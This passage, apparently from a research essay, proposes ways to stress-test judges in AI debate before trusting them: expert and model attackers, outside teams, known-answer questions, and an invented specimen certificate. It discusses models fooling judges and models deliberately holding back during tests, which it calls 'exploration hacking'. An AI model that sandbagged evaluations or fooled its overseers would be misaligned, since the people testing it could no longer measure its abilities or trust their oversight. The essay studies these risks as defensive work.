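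Training lets a debater reuse a trick that worked on earlier questions, which best-of-N selection can't do. Training on the real judge's verdicts also avoids the risk that an attack tuned on a surrogate judge won't transfer to the real one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained debaters on a model judge's verdicts, but none of the human experiments described earlier trained debaters on the verdicts of human judges.

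Hiring experts has a precedent. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher describes hiring half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories the judge hadn't read. *alignment workshop 2023* (2023), a set of slides on the same study, reports that judges were right 84 percent of the time and calls the work "a fairly intensive many-month effort." Experts who attack a judge today should also be given the trained debaters, the search programs and the transcripts of earlier attacks.

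Later attackers in the series won't always be stronger. A prompted model may persuade people better than an expert does, as Hackenburg and colleagues found in one-on-one conversations. Testers should therefore try each attacker as both a dishonest Alice and a dishonest Bob, and report the results for every attacker.

### Outsiders and new questions

The protocol's designers should attack it first because they know it best, but a certificate should depend on attacks by other people. Carlini and colleagues quote Richard Feynman's advice that "you must not fool yourself—and you are the easiest person to fool." They estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defense, only one re-tested existing defenses.

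Outsiders need a working copy of the system. According to Carlini and colleagues, the researchers who broke the 2018 image defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. A developer may keep some information secret, but only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out from the system's answers. The random choice of a judge for the next debate meets both conditions, but the judge's instructions probably don't, because thousands of verdicts could reveal a lot about them.

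The test questions need known answers, so that testers don't have to rely on another fallible model to judge whether an attack worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no clear link between how far a jailbreak attack had progressed and how harmful people rated the resulting answers. The attacks may have been exploiting quirks of the grader. In their main debate runs, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the known answers only to measure accuracy, never to reward the debaters, and kept half of their problems out of training.

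The questions should also be new to the judge. A model may have seen published questions in training, and a person may learn from one debate how to judge the next. Carro and colleagues avoided the second problem by showing each person only one debate.

Requiring known answers may make a test too easy. In its alignment research agenda, UK AISI warns that tasks people can easily check may be unusually favourable to oversight methods and so hide their failures. One partial solution is "sandwiching," which tests whether a less expert person working with an AI can match an expert.

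Testers should also plot attack success against budget. In this invented example, the attackers practise on other questions before the test.

| Practice verdicts | Judge A fooled | Judge B fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 6% |

Judge B is the better choice for a training run that uses 100,000 verdicts, but a tester who stopped at 1,000 verdicts would choose judge A. Judge A's error rate may also still be rising.

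### Attackers that hold back

A model may attack a judge less effectively than it could. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit on an AI agent's computation changes how capable it appears, so a low limit could accidentally make a judge look robust. The model may also refuse to argue for a falsehood, or learn to answer correctly because that is an easier way to win. Testers can fix these last two problems by retraining the model not to refuse and by assigning it the wrong answer to defend.

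A model might also know how to fool the judge but deliberately not do it during the test. UK AISI uses the term "exploration hacking" for a model that avoids giving its best answers in training so that training won't change its behaviour. Whether this happens in practice is, according to UK AISI, an open question.

UK AISI suggests using the best of many attempts by a trusted model as a rough minimum for what a stronger model should be able to find. Suppose a weaker, trusted model fools the judge on 15 percent of questions when it gets 1,000 attempts at each, while a stronger model trained to fool the judge manages only 4 percent. Either the training went badly or the stronger model is holding back. UK AISI also suggests freezing one debater and training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it would count that as evidence against exploration hacking.

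Planted weaknesses are less useful here, because a model that recognised the exercise could exploit them and ignore the real ones. Using both human experts and models from several developers makes it less likely that every attacker is holding back.

### A specimen certificate

A certificate should record the test conditions and the events that would invalidate it. Every name and number in this example is invented.

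| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | Model J, version 3, with fixed instructions; the majority of nine votes decides |
| Protocol | Alice answers, Bob replies in up to 150 words, and Alice responds in up to 150 |
| Attackers | Two outside teams using every method in the series; their strongest model was Debater D |
| Attack budget | One million practice verdicts on other questions and 3,200 hours of expert time |
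| Question set | 600 new biology questions with known answers, similar to those that trained debaters put to the judge |
| Result with a dishonest Alice | A false answer won on 12 questions (2 percent); error bound 3.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence |
| Result with a dishonest Bob | A right answer lost on 30 questions (5 percent); error bound 6.8 percent, with 95 percent confidence |
| Planted weaknesses | The attackers found 18 of 20; an untrained debater found 2 |
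| The certificate expires if | a new debater wins more than 55 percent of its debates against Debater D; training uses more than one million verdicts; anyone changes the judge or the rules; more than 5 percent of the judge's questions fall outside biology; anyone finds an attack that exceeds either error bound; or six months pass |

The 95 percent confidence accounts only for chance in the choice of the 600 questions, not for the possibility that both teams missed a better attack. The specimen also doesn't establish whether 3.3 percent is low enough, a question Buhl and colleagues leave open.

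The expiry events resemble what Buhl and colleagues call "defeaters," possible facts that would undermine the evidence in a safety case. One defeater they list is that the system may become more capable as training continues. A stronger debater is a good reason to end a certificate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that in all four of Engels and colleagues' games, oversight became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

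Because training is supposed to make debaters stronger, this certificate could become invalid during a training run. The developer would have to pause training regularly to match the current debater against Debater D and sample the questions reaching the judge. Irving points out in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that the developer can read these questions from the debates.

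### What UK AISI asks about human judges

*Cognitive Science*, another part of UK AISI's research agenda, lists open questions about human judges. Does it help to give confident verdicts more weight, combine several people's verdicts, let people discuss the case or give them more time? Can people use help from weaker AI systems without ignoring it or relying on it too much?

Most of these questions are about making judges more accurate. Attackers can test each proposed improvement with the procedure above, which is designed to find ways to make judges fail. For example, UK AISI notes that people can partly judge whether to trust an expert from surface features such as tone and confidence, and asks whether AI models give similar signals. Such a signal might work on ordinary debaters but stop working once training rewards debaters for imitating it.

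UK AISI also wants experiments on how small changes in the input affect a debate's outcome. Testers could include a simple version among the fixed tricks by rewording an argument without changing its content and checking whether the verdict changes. The agenda also raises the possibility that there are reliable ways to "jailbreak" people. Training debaters on human verdicts would be the most direct way to look for them.

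UK AISI notes that people who audit AI systems can find it hard to stay alert for rare problems when nearly everything they check is fine. The same could happen to debate judges. If half the debates in a test contain an attack, judges may be more careful than they would be in a job where one debate in a hundred does. Testers should run at least part of the test with the proportion of attacks they expect in practice.

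### Too expensive and too late?

The illustrative costs in the table of attackers add up to about $526,000, not counting training compute. A developer would have to repeat much of this work for each new judge, subject and generation of debaters. Testing ten subjects four times a year would cost about $21 million. A company that trains frontier models could afford that, but a university group couldn't.

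More resources also don't let anyone test debaters that don't exist yet. UK AISI acknowledges that researchers usually run alignment tests to learn about future models, and that experiments on current models may not be enough to ensure safety. It hopes to combine such experiments with mathematical guarantees.

Even a late or limited test can rule out a bad judge, sometimes cheaply. If a $2,000 test shows that stock tricks make lies win more often than honest answers, the developer can reject the judge without training a single debater. Stronger debaters could use the same tricks, so a failed test remains useful evidence when they arrive, though a passed test may not. One exception is a judge that failed because Bob was too weak to help, which is worth testing again with a better Bob.

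A developer who tests many judges can end up with a bad one by chance. If attackers have a 90 percent chance of catching each bad judge and the developer tests 20 of them, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will pass. A developer who keeps testing until a judge passes will then choose that one. The certificate should therefore state how many judges the developer tried, and a new team should attack the one that passed.
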